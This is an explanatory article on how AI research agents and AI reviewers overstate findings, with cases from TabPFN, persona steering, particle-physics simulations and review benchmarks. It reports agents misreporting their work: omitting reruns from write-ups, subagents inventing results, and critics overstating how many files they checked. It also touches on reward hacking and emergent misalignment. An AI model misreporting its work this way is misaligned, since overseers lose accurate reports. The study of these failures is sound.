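Another of the agent's negative claims, about concept shift, was sound. In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct answers (the labels) change. For example, a hospital might see the same kinds of patients, but a new treatment has changed their outcomes. A detector without the new outcomes receives the same kind of data before and after the change, so it can't raise the alarm more often afterward. This argument applies to every detector that lacks the new labels, so it doesn't depend on how many the agent tried.

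Nguyen and colleagues also prove that no detector in a defined class, which includes CALD, can respond only to harmful shifts. These detectors react to changes anywhere in the data, but a network's accuracy changes only when more or less of the data falls where the network makes mistakes. Some harmless shifts will therefore also affect the detectors.

Failed experiments support much weaker conclusions. Suppose the agent had drawn n signals at random from all the possible ones, and a share p of those would work. Suppose also that each test has a chance w of recognizing a working signal, which is the test's power. The chance that all n tests fail is (1 − pw)ⁿ. The largest share of working signals that would still leave a 5% chance of this is

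p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / w

With six tests that never miss a working signal, p is 39%. If each test has 80% power, p rises to 49%. The agent needed only one working signal, and even 59 failures in a row with perfect tests would be compatible with about 5% of signals working.

The agent's position was worse than this because it had chosen the signals by hand instead of at random, so it could have missed an entire type of signal. CALD's signal appears only during retraining, and someone who inspected only the unchanged network would probably not find it.

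A positive control is a case where the experimenter already knows the effect is present. If a test misses the effect there, a negative result elsewhere is weak evidence that the effect is absent. Nguyen and colleagues made an artificial dataset in which they could reduce the network's accuracy by a chosen amount. CALD did no better than chance when there was no shift, improved steadily as the network's accuracy fell, and was perfect at the most severe setting. If one of the agent's signals had passed a control like this before failing on other data, the failure would have been more informative.

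The agent could have made a narrower claim that its experiments supported. It could have listed the signals it tested, described the datasets and shifts, and said that none of the signals beat a simple confidence score by more than a stated amount. Other researchers could then have skipped those tests and still pursued the approach.

### A headline claim that the agent overturned

The other agent investigated whether developers can control a language model's personality by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Ideally, each change would control the strength of one trait, and developers could combine the changes. The main alternative is activation steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs.

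The agent had planned to show that training a trait would also affect untrained behaviour, but it dropped the plan after an early test showed no effect. It then studied five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. An AI reviewer gave its first draft 3 out of 10, and the agent ran stronger experiments that the reviewer had asked for.

The agent also tested a rival steering method with an identical training budget, and it accepted the result, which overturned the paper's headline claim. Kirgis and colleagues don't say exactly what the old claim was. But David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper, described its new headline result as a concession that changing weights is no better than steering when both methods have equal capacity. The earlier advantage had apparently come from an unequal comparison. The same kind of matched test would have exposed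 several of the misleading comparisons in other agents' papers.

The new conclusion is also limited because the agent mainly measured each trait by counting words from a list, such as words typical of cheerful text. Africa pointed out that this may be circular, because training a model on cheerful text will make it use more of those words. A measure this crude could also miss a real difference between the two methods.

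Another of the agent's negative results needed a positive control. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. The agent trained models to imitate only the style of a misaligned model and found no broader bad behaviour. Africa considered this potentially significant, but suspected that the agent's small training sets were a major reason the effect did not appear. To check, the agent could have trained a model on harmful answers with the same procedure. If that had not produced emergent misalignment either, the negative result would have been weak evidence that style alone does not cause it.

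*Persona Cartography* (Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2026), the human team's paper, reports more positive results on the main question. The team used five traits from personality psychology instead of choosing their own, and tested six models from three families. The effects of their weight changes roughly added up when the changes were combined, and the changes also influenced behaviour such as frustration and flattery. These results don't contradict the agent's finding about steering. When the team compared weight changes with a form of steering in long conversations, both kept the trait stable, and the team noted that they had not matched the strength of the two methods.

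### Caveats instead of experiments

Dishonest records probably don't explain the bad conclusions in these two cases. Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code the agents committed, which included a single script for reproducing all the results. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments or data to make a result more convincing. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. However, Nguyen noticed that the main paper and its appendix described two different rules for the alarm.

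The AI reviewers also gave the agents plenty of warning. Their final reviews raised many of the same problems as the human experts:

| Paper | Human expert | AI reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFN | The agent generalized from a few failed signals | Six failed statistics don't show that internal signals have no advantage |
| TabPFN | The proposed alarm repeats earlier work | The alarm is an off-the-shelf method |
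| TabPFN | The validation is insufficient | The agent compared its alarm with its own weaker versions of published methods |
| Personality | The agent picked the traits by hand | The traits are the easiest possible case |
| Personality | The word-list measure may be circular | The word list may measure topic instead of verbosity |

The subagent reviewer never recommended acceptance, even over ten rounds of review for the TabPFN paper. The agents ran some extra experiments and robustness checks, but they mostly responded to the fundamental criticisms by narrowing claims and adding caveats. The TabPFN agent finished with 59% of its model credits unspent.

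A caveat can fix an overreaching claim only if it changes the claim itself. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper's honesty and said it documented its limitations thoroughly, sometimes even overstating them. Yet the introduction still presented the unsupported conclusion as a major contribution. Caveats can also make a paper harder to read. Africa found the personality paper so heavily hedged that it was often hard to tell what the agent had done.

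The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, but it barely separated accepted from rejected human-written papers in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. The subagent and the other outside tools were far more critical, and one review faulted the results for depending on single runs. Both agents cited the Stanford recommendation in their final reports.

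Part of the problem was that the reviews listed the most serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The subagent's verdicts were also too generous, mostly "weak reject" for papers that the experts clearly rejected. Kirgis and colleagues add that they can't tell how accurate the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate.

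When a test on a second network seemed to reverse the TabPFN agent's negative finding, the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. Rechecking was right, but it isn't clear whether the agent checked the results that agreed with its conclusion as closely. Checking only the unwelcome results would tend to protect a conclusion even when it was wrong.

The setup may also have encouraged a negative paper. The agents had to submit something and could not report that they had failed to answer the question. They also started with their most ambitious ideas and tested them on weak data, so they tended to discard the best ideas first. Some members of the team thought that settling on a negative result so early was similar to reward hacking. The study did not count it as reward hacking, because its definition covered only papers that used an appealing but unsupported result to win a high score.

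### How much two rejections show

To check whether the harness had caused the problems, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different ideas, and had little left for larger experiments or for writing. It did use a dataset with a real shift, but its experiments were also too small, and it also reported a negative finding. Sol had left its reruns out of its InnovationEval report, but in this task it registered its hypotheses in advance and did not invent a positive result. One possible reason is that InnovationEval rewarded a higher score, while this task had no single number to raise.

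The study's negative result needs the same caution as the agents'. If the two questions were a random sample of research problems, two rejections would be compatible with an acceptance rate as high as 78%, by the formula above. The detailed reviews are more informative than the count, since neither paper was close to acceptance. But the study had no positive control, such as a human team given the same question and six days, so it can't show how hard the task was.

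The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team, also co-wrote the human TabPFN paper. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 session resets in the TabPFN run and five in the other run, and each reset lost some of the agent's working context. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the two papers were similarly poor. That is weak evidence, since the run with more resets got the lower score.

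Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote an essay about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, in AI as Normal Technology. In it, they acknowledge that they are known for their position in the debate over whether AI will soon automate its own development. The paper describes that position as the view that an imminent runaway to superintelligence is unlikely. They recruited collaborators with other views, published the disagreements, and want people who disagree with them on the core team for future studies.

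A reader objected that the study had tested a combination of model and harness, not the model alone. AI as Normal Technology agreed in its reply that researchers should evaluate the two together. It pointed to the Codex run, which had many of the same problems, and to the code and prompts it had released.

The team calls the findings tentative and plans to test more papers and newer models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. The team could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

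## Explanations that the agent's own data contradict: a particle-physics simulation

An agent can report a real effect and still be wrong about its cause. In InnovationEval, only further runs could have measured how much the agents' mechanisms contributed. Eulig, of Harvard University's physics department, studied agents working with a physics simulation and found wrong explanations that took little or no new work to refute, because the agents' own data already contradicted them.

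### Telling two particles apart

The agents had to find out whether a single light detector in glacial ice can tell muons from electrons from the arrival times of the light they produce. Muons are heavier relatives of electrons, and both emit a faint glow called Cherenkov light when they move through ice faster than light does. The agents used Geant4, a program that simulates particles passing through matter. Each run simulated 50 particles of the same type and energy, passing the detector at a chosen distance between 10 and 25 metres.

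A muon travels straight for 100 metres or more and gives off light at a fixed angle, so only one short stretch of its track sends light directly to the detector. That light arrives first, within a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Other light follows, including light that scattered in the ice and light from electrons that the muon knocked loose. An electron sets off a shower of particles a few metres across, whose light arrives over about ten nanoseconds.

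Muon light therefore has a sharper start, which the early-photon fraction measures:

f(W) = photons that arrive less than W after the first one / all photons in the event

An event is the passage of one particle. The best window W is about one nanosecond. If the detector records 20 photons from an event and 7 of them, including the first, arrive within W, the fraction is 0.35. In data from three of the agents, the fraction at 10 metres averaged 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

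The obvious alternative is the spread, or standard deviation, of the arrival times. The muon's spread is 2 to 4 nanoseconds larger than the electron's at 20 and 25 metres, as one might expect because a muon's light comes from a long track. But at 10 metres the spreads are about equal, because the muon's sharp peak with a few late photons happens to have the same standard deviation as the electron's broader cluster. Removing the latest 5% of photons from each event cut the muon's spread at 10 metres from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds, but barely changed the early-photon fraction.

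The early-photon fraction has its own weakness at 25 metres, where the detector catches only about four photons per event. The first photon alone then makes the fraction at least about a quarter for either particle. Averaged over about 500 pooled events per particle at that distance, the fractions were 0.43 and 0.42, too close to tell the particles apart. Muons had the higher fraction in every run at 10, 17 and 20 metres, but the lower one in 11 of 26 runs at 25 metres.

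### Four sets of instructions

Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the task 20 times, five times with each of four prompts.

| Prompt | What the agent received | Chose the early-photon fraction | Right-looking result, wrong explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended | The question and the simulator | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Structured | Fixed distances and five required steps, including a challenge to its own conclusions | 1 of 5, with too wide a window | 0 of 5 |
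| Measure supplied | The formula and the physics behind it | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Misleading background | Both measures, with a false claim about one of them | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

An episode counts in the last column only if the agent's result held up when Eulig recomputed it from the agent's data. The agent's explanation also had to contradict those data or be stated as covering conditions for which the data didn't support it. Four of the 20 episodes met both tests.

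Eight more episodes, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each ran once on every prompt, added three cases. Eulig counted four in an earlier abstract. The fourth was probably an episode in which Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed almost complete separation at 10 metres, although its own data gave an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. In the later version of the paper, this episode counts as an ordinary failure because the result was wrong as well as the explanation.

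No agent found the early-photon fraction in the open-ended condition, but all five computed it correctly when given the formula. If the prompt had made no difference, a split of 0 to 5 would have had less than a 1% chance of occurring. The agents given the formula reported AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.97 at 10 metres and warned that the measure looked unreliable at 25 metres. This positive control showed that the agents could do the analysis once they knew what to compute.

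The five agents with the structured prompt came close. All of them computed some version of the fraction, but four tried only windows of 5 nanoseconds or more, which mix the sharp start with everything after it. The separation looked weak, so they switched to counting photons or combining several measures. Like the agent that rejected six signals from TabPFN, they gave up a promising idea after a poor test. Two of the five correctly explained the muon's late photons, and their explanation implies that the window should be narrow, but neither used a narrow one.

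### The right answer at 10 metres for the wrong reason

Three of the open-ended agents computed a fraction that looked similar but used a different window. They counted the photons in the first 20 to 25% of each event's own time range, from its first photon to its last.

| Measure | Distance | Muons | Electrons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 20 to 25% of the event's range | 10 m | 0.69 | 0.92 |
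| First 20 to 25% of the event's range | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| First nanosecond | 10 m | 0.37 | 0.17 |

At 10 metres the relative window separates the particles well. All three agents concluded from this that electron light has the sharper start, and two described that light as concentrated in the leading edge. The fixed window of one nanosecond shows the opposite on the same events, but none of the agents computed it.

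The relative window depended mostly on the number of photons. At 10 metres, a typical electron event has 114 photons and a typical muon event has 14. With more photons, one is more likely to arrive very late, and a single late photon stretches the whole range of arrival times.

Suppose the main burst of light lasts 30 nanoseconds in both events. If the electron event also has one late photon at 200 nanoseconds, the first quarter of its time range lasts 50 nanoseconds and contains 113 of its 114 photons, a fraction of 0.99. If the muon event has no late photon, the first quarter of its range lasts 7.5 nanoseconds and might contain 9 of its 14 photons, a fraction of 0.64. At 25 metres, both kinds of event have about four photons, and the difference disappears.

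The agents noticed that the separation faded with distance and limited their claims to short distances. They were right about where the measure works, but their explanation was still false, because muon light has the sharper start at 10 metres too. The explanation could also mislead a reader into expecting the measure to recognize a low-energy electron at 10 metres, since that electron's shower is compact too. The measure would probably fail, because such an electron produces less light, which would bring its photon count closer to a muon's.

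The agents could have tested their explanation without knowing the better measure. They could have discarded photons at random from the electron events until 14 were left, then recomputed the fraction. If the shape of the light pulse caused the gap, much of the gap should have remained. One of the three agents had chosen the photon count as its main measure, so it already knew that the counts differed.

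These three cases depend partly on how one reads the agents' wording. Eulig takes "leading edge" to mean the first light to arrive. An agent could reply that it meant the window it had defined, which would make its statement about electrons true. But the agent would still have given the wrong cause for the gap, which came mainly from the photon counts.

### Episode 19

The misleading prompt told agents that electrons should have the higher early-photon fraction because their showers are compact. All five agents who received it checked the claim against their data and rejected it. In episode 19, the agent's table for the one-nanosecond window was clear:

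| Distance | Muons | Electrons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m | 0.365 | 0.170 |
| 20 m | 0.365 | 0.200 |
| 25 m | 0.363 | 0.338 |

The agent then chose the spread as its main measure. It argued that the geometry of a muon's track produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds at every distance. It dismissed the early-photon fraction, claiming that the direction of the difference was inconsistent.

The agent's own tables contradict its explanation. At 10 metres, where the explanation predicts the largest difference, the spread was 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons. The early-photon fraction, which the agent had called inconsistent, was higher for muons at all three distances.

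Eulig also counts the gap between 6.73 and the claimed 10 to 15 nanoseconds as a contradiction. Whether it is one depends on what the agent meant by spread, because light spread evenly over 15 nanoseconds has a standard deviation of only about 4.3 nanoseconds. The complaint about the early-photon fraction is also partly true, since the order often flips at 25 metres in other runs. But the spread has the same problem at 10 metres, where the order flipped in 10 of 25 runs. The agent had seen neither pattern in its own table.

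The agent therefore changed its mind when the data contradicted someone else's claim, but it didn't test its own explanation in the same way. The prompt may have encouraged this. It required both measures at all three distances, which exposed the planted error, and then a physical explanation, but it didn't require the agent to test that explanation.

### Running the next condition

Eulig proposes a regime-shift check, where a regime is a set of conditions such as a distance. The first Gemini 2.5 Flash case shows how it works:

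1. Take the explanation and the scope the agent gives it. The agent wrote that electron showers broaden the light, so electrons have the larger spread at every distance tested.
2. Turn it into a prediction with a direction, for a nearby condition that the agent did not use to justify the claim. Here, the electron spread should be larger at 20 metres.
3. Find the data for that condition, or run the simulation once more. The agent already had a run at 20 metres.
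4. See whether the prediction holds. The spread was 9.10 nanoseconds for electrons and 10.25 for muons, so it fails, and a person should review the claim before anyone relies on it.

In the other two Gemini cases, the agents used the opposite rule, that muons have the larger spread, and their data contradicted that too. The table gives the spreads in nanoseconds, with muons first.

| Agent and prompt | Its rule | 10 m | 20 m | 25 m |
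| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, structured | Electrons larger | 4.73 / 5.68 | 10.25 / 9.10 | 8.84 / 6.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, structured | Muons larger | 4.27 / 5.98 | 10.24 / 8.35 | 11.89 / 6.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, misleading background | Muons larger | 8.30 / 6.90 | 12.32 / 5.94 | 8.04 / 8.89 |

Because of its mistake, Gemini 2.5 Pro told users to classify an event at 10 metres as muon-like if the spread was above 3.79 nanoseconds. Electrons had the larger spread at that distance, so the rule would tend to pick out electrons instead. In the last case, the agent reported the reversal at 25 metres and attributed it to scattering, but still called the spread a robust indicator.

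The check flags these three cases and episode 19. It does not flag the three agents with the relative window, because they had already said that their measure fades with distance. For those agents, Eulig uses a second check, which computes the early-photon fraction on each agent's own events and shows that muon light has the sharper start. The second check requires knowing the right measure in advance, so it suits replications better than new discoveries.

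*Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes a problem whose answer nobody knew in advance. An agent's analysis reproduced published values to within 2%, but the values shifted between the simulated collision and the simulated detector, and the agents had to find out which step caused the shift and why. The regime-shift check could still be useful there, because it needs only the agent's explanation and another condition to test.

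### What the check can miss

The two checks together flag all seven cases, but Eulig designed them after labelling the episodes, so this result is weak evidence of how many new cases they would catch. A wrong explanation passes the regime-shift check if it happens to predict the right direction at the next condition, and an explanation too vague to predict a direction can't be tested with that check.

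The check can also reject a correct explanation by chance. Muons do have a higher early-photon fraction where there are enough photons, but a single 50-event run at 25 metres would have contradicted that in 11 of 26 cases. The reversal that triggered the flag in the last row of the table was also due to chance. When Eulig pooled the runs, muons had the larger spread at 25 metres. Flagging the agent's rule was still correct, since the pooled spreads are about equal at 10 metres. Eulig says the check needs at most one extra simulation run, but in some conditions one run is too few.

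### One task and one set of labels

All the evidence comes from one simulation, and Eulig labelled the episodes alone, after they were finished. The simulation data are public, so others can recompute the numbers. Deciding whether an explanation contradicts them still takes judgement.

Eulig claims that the failure exists but makes no claim about how common it is. Four cases in 20 would be compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%, and that range applies only to this mix of four prompts.

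The study gives little evidence about how to prevent the failure. With Claude Opus 4.6, wrong explanations appeared in three of five open-ended episodes and none of the five structured ones. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The structured prompt also fixed the distances, so any improvement may not have come from the self-criticism it required. Both Gemini models gave wrong explanations under the structured prompt, but they ran in a different harness, so their difference from Claude could be due to the model, the harness or chance.

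### False causes in everyday work

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a case where the model attributed an alert to the wrong cause, which it could have ruled out by checking a timestamp. An employee had asked the model to monitor a change to a live system. The change caused an incident, and the model listed the alert as part of it. The employee found the alert odd and asked if the model was sure. The alert had gone off about three and a half minutes before the change went live, so the change couldn't have caused it.

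The model had copied the claim from another agent's report, and the copied line already put the alert about four minutes before the change. Strictly speaking, the evidence wasn't confounded, because the order of events ruled this cause out. As in episode 19, though, the model could have refuted the explanation from information it already had. Anthropic grouped it with other unverified guesses that the model had stated as facts, which appeared in 41 of 886 sessions. Claude itself searched the transcripts, so the count is only approximate.

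An earlier card, for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a question that a single test could answer. A user asked whether a program needed to insert a placeholder reply after certain messages. The model first said that Anthropic's interface didn't need the placeholder and that it was probably there to help with caching. It then said that the interface would reject two user messages in a row without it. When the user asked for a test, the interface accepted both messages. Anthropic points out that the model had confidently given two contradictory explanations before running the test. After the test, the model said it had been wrong on all counts, although it had been right at first that the interface didn't need the placeholder.

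Newer models sometimes handle misleading evidence better than older ones. In one biology test, models had to predict which changes to a virus's protein shell would still let it package its genetic material. Some conditions supplied training data from a different variant of the virus, and several older models did worse with those data than without them. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 recognized that the data might be misleading. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 corrected for the confounding more consistently and got better results.

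A model that recognizes the problem in a test may still fail to check its claims in daily work. In its card for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model still often states guesses as facts when it could easily check them, and fails to verify important claims, though its weaknesses are milder than those of some earlier models.

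## What review of the step from results to claims can catch

Most of the errors in these cases could be found without special skill, by comparing a sentence with a table, counting the runs in a folder or running one more experiment. The agents' instructions rarely required these checks, but a review procedure can require them.

### Checking a paper claim by claim

The reviewer can be a person or another model, but needs the artifacts as well as the write-up. The procedure has seven steps:

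1. List every claim, including those in the title, abstract and captions.
2. Write down each claim's scope, the comparison it makes and any cause it implies.
3. Link each of these parts to an artifact, or mark it as unsupported.
4. Count all the runs the agent made, not only the ones it reported.
5. Compare the compute, data and tuning that each side received.
6. Name the cheapest new run that could refute the claim.
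7. Do that run, or narrow the claim until the existing evidence supports it.

In the invented mathematics example, one run with a new term scored 71.2% on 500 problems and one without it scored 70.4%. The agent claimed that the method scored 71.2%, that it beat the baseline, that it improves reasoning in language models, and that lower gradient variance caused the improvement. A title such as "Stable Reasoning through Variance Control" would add another claim, because "stable" suggests that scores vary little between runs. The agent ran each method only once, so it could not know how much scores vary.

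The claim about reasoning is the broadest. It covers all language models and all kinds of reasoning, and it implies that the new term caused the gain. The result files cover only one model and one dataset, so the reviewer marks the rest of the claim as unsupported. The files contain no evidence about gradient variance.

The reviewer needs the job history to count the runs, since the agent may have ignored or deleted some results. Suppose the history shows two more runs of the new method, which scored 70.2 and 69.8. The average of the three is then 70.4, the same as the baseline's score, so the improvement disappears. If the history shows only the two reported runs, the agent didn't select the best of several runs, but the reviewer still can't tell how much the scores vary.

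The configuration files should show whether both sides of the comparison had the same number of training steps, the same data and the same number of learning rates to choose from. A new term can also make each step slower, so the reviewer should compare training hours as well as steps.

Before starting a new run, the reviewer can look at the saved answers. The new model solved 356 problems and the baseline solved 352. Suppose they disagreed on 64 problems, and the new model was right on 34 of them and the baseline on 30. If each of the 64 had been equally likely to favour either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about 70% of the time. The test is too small to show a difference even between these two models, let alone between the methods.

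The useful training run that takes the least compute is a second run of the baseline with a new seed. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, two baseline runs will differ by at least 0.8 points about 48% of the time, so one extra run has almost an even chance of showing that a change of seed can produce a gap that large. Confirming that a gap of 0.8 points is real would take about 16 runs per side, so it makes sense to try the extra baseline run first.

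Testing the broader claims takes even less compute. The reviewer can score the two saved models on a newer dataset without any training. To test the claim about gradient variance, the reviewer can load a few saved checkpoints, compute the gradient on many small batches with and without the new term, and compare the variance. If the term doesn't reduce the variance, the explanation is wrong. If it does, someone still has to test whether the lower variance raised the score.

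If nobody runs these tests, the claims have to shrink:

| Original claim | Evidence in the files | Cheapest check | Wording without the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The run scored 71.2 | The result file | Score the saved model again | Unchanged |
| The method beats the baseline | One run per side | Run the baseline again with a new seed | "One run with the term solved 356 problems and one without it solved 352. We did not measure variation between seeds." |
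| It improves reasoning in language models | One model, one dataset | Score both saved models on a newer dataset | "We tested one model on one set of mathematics problems." |
| It lowers gradient variance | None | Measure the scatter at saved checkpoints | "We expected lower gradient variance but did not measure it." |

The title and abstract have to change too. In the TabPFN study, the agent answered its AI reviewers mostly with caveats and left the unsupported conclusion in the introduction.

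### What exposes each kind of failure

A careful reader can catch some failures from the paper alone, but others take a new experiment or years of experience in the field to catch. The table sorts the failures by the minimum a reviewer needs to catch them.

| What the reviewer needs | Kind of failure | Case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The text alone | Conclusion too broad for the evidence | An AI reviewer with only the PDF objected that six failed statistics could not rule out every internal signal in TabPFN |
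| The text alone | Text that contradicts a chart | The workshop paper called two networks about equally accurate, but its own chart showed one far ahead |
| Text, code and logs | Misdescribed method | The workshop paper's code penalized embeddings instead of hidden states |
| Text, code and logs | Number from the wrong source | Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced a new method's reported fidelity of 0.9992 to the baseline |
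| Text, code and logs | Inflated scope | A compiler paper claimed 87 benchmark programs, and its files supported 20 |
| Text, code and logs | Favourable choice of datasets | The AI Scientist-v2 chose four datasets from a list of 20 that a reader of the paper would not see |
| Text, code and logs | Best run reported as typical | InnovationEval's transcripts contained reruns that GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left out |
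| Text, code and logs | Explanation that the data contradict | In Eulig's episode 19, the spreads were nearly equal where the agent's explanation predicted the largest gap |
| A new experiment | Unequal comparison | Five separate attempts with the original harness solved more tasks than harness evolution did |
| A new experiment | Gain that doesn't carry over | A method that worked on chat data and mathematics made results worse on programming |
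| Knowledge of the field | Old idea presented as new | A reader of GPT-6 Astra's code had to know SDPO to recognize it |
| Knowledge of the field | Plausible explanation based on a poor measure | Eulig had to know which time window to use before showing that muon light starts more sharply |

A reviewer can catch some of these failures from the text alone, but only if the agent discloses the relevant facts, such as its use of a single dataset. The code and logs expose half of the failures in the table, which is consistent with the lower scores that reviewers with file access gave the 117 papers by coding agents.

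### How much automated critics find

Language models have become fairly good at finding mistakes in manuscripts. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields and tested several review systems on them. The best system, which ran on GPT-5.5, found 72% of the errors. It found 83% of the false claims and 85% of the errors in experimental design or analysis, such as reversed cause and effect, but only 47% of the small changes to formulas and numbers.

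These rates probably overstate how well the system would detect overreach. A planted false claim conflicts with the rest of the paper, which was written around a different claim, but an agent that overreaches usually repeats the same conclusion throughout its paper. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) supports this caution, reporting that every review system it covers did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had planted.

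Missing information is especially hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and some by deleting it. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. One of these deletions removed the preregistration details and the statement that all measures and exclusions had been reported. No system flagged that the paper might have left some out. An agent that leaves its reruns out of a paper creates the same kind of gap, and a reviewer who sees only the paper will probably miss it too.

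Neither study measured false alarms systematically. Nguyen and colleagues put their system online, where users liked 407 of its comments and disliked 283. A language model classed 109 of the disliked comments as false alarms. But users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so the comments they rated may not be typical.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured both the errors that 12 AI reviewers missed and the false complaints they made. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and also gave each reviewer clean copies. They used a panel of language models and some calculation tools to judge which complaints about the clean copies were false. One of the reviewers was their own system, Skepthical, which uses separate agents to check the mathematics, the numbers and the cited papers.

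| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | False complaints, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False complaints, machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skepthical | 71% | 3% | 77% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61% | 3% | 81% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence instruction | 61% | 9% | 64% | 9% |

The 3% is a share of all complaints about clean papers, so it doesn't show how many clean papers drew a false complaint. The team also used Skepthical's mathematics module to judge whether complaints about mathematics were correct, which may have given Skepthical an advantage.

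Skepthical's strict structure did help with checking citations, because it required the system to download cited papers. Anthropic's Claude Code could download them but never did. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 47% of the planted citation errors, compared with 27% for Claude Code with detailed instructions. In machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature better, Skepthical had no advantage. Reviewers often skip optional checks, which is a good reason to make the steps of a claim review mandatory.

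Zubeldia and colleagues left out missing controls, inadequate experiments and questions of interpretation because these often have no clear right answer. Many of the failures in agents' papers are of these kinds. The closest test with both error rates is still the one by Luo and colleagues. Their auditor, given code and logs, caught 78% of faulty projects and flagged 30% of sound ones.

Review is difficult partly because reviewers disagree about what counts as an overclaim. In *K-Bench* (2026), three AI judges assessed each of 1,602 runs in which agents handled real scientific requests. At least one judge found overclaiming in 54% of runs, but all three found it in only 13%, so the measured rate depends heavily on how many judges must agree. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score how far each claim in a paper exceeds the evidence in the paper's body. This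 could help reviewers catch claims that go beyond the reported results, but it would not reveal results that the agent left out.

A reviewer can also get a high detection rate by flagging nearly every paper. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS 120B reported "clear errors" in more than 90% of the articles in six journals. Some of those articles surely had errors, but warnings about nearly every paper don't help an editor decide which ones to act on.

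*SciReview* shows how much penalizing false alarms can lower a model's score as a reviewer. Experts planted conceptual errors in research texts, and GPT-5.4 found 62% of them on average. When a single false alarm disqualified a whole review, GPT-5.4's score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%. Which model is the better reviewer depends on whether a person will check its complaints before anyone acts on them.

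### Critics that abstain and critics that approve

Some research systems include their own critics. One agent proposes a claim, another criticizes it and a third tries to refute it. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark from the 2026 ICML conference, tests whether this reduces the false discovery rate:

false discovery rate = false claims accepted / all claims accepted

The test used five models and covered biomedical claims, artificial statistical experiments and judgements of scientific novelty. With the critics in place, models often answered "uncertain" and so failed to accept many true claims, as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did. GPT-5.4 instead accepted nearly everything, with a false discovery rate of 0.75.

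The false discovery rate is hard to interpret on its own. If 75 of 100 claims are false, a critic that accepts all 100 has a rate of 0.75. For a critic that calls all 100 uncertain, the rate is undefined because it accepts none. GPT-5.4's figure may therefore mostly reflect how many false claims the test contained. A useful report on a critic would also give the share of true claims it accepted and how often it gave no verdict.

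Repeated self-refinement, in which a model revises its own work, raised the false discovery rate for every model. A plausible reason is that revision without new evidence makes a claim more persuasive but no better supported. Several of the models are old, and their successors may behave differently.

Separate critics can overclaim too, so a critic's statement that it checked all the claims needs to be compared with a log of its work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compares what agents told users about a review with the files they had opened. In one review of proofs, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 files, found none of the three planted defects and gave a misleading account of its coverage. In a security audit, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of 100 files and also overstated its coverage. These are unusually clear examples, chosen partly for their low coverage,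 so they don't show how often agents overclaim.

### Whether it helps to ask for accuracy

A simpler remedy is to tell the agent not to overstate its results. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found that such a request could make matters worse. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They then looked for three ways in which a summary can widen a finding:

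- It drops a number or a limit on who the finding covers, so that "the patients in this trial" becomes "patients".
- It changes the past tense to the present, so that "reduced" becomes "reduces".
- It turns a description into advice, so that a promising treatment becomes one that doctors should use.

In one trial, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" and left out the dose, the period and the comparison.

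Across all the models, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in a summary as in the original abstract. For full medical articles, the odds were almost five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by human experts (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

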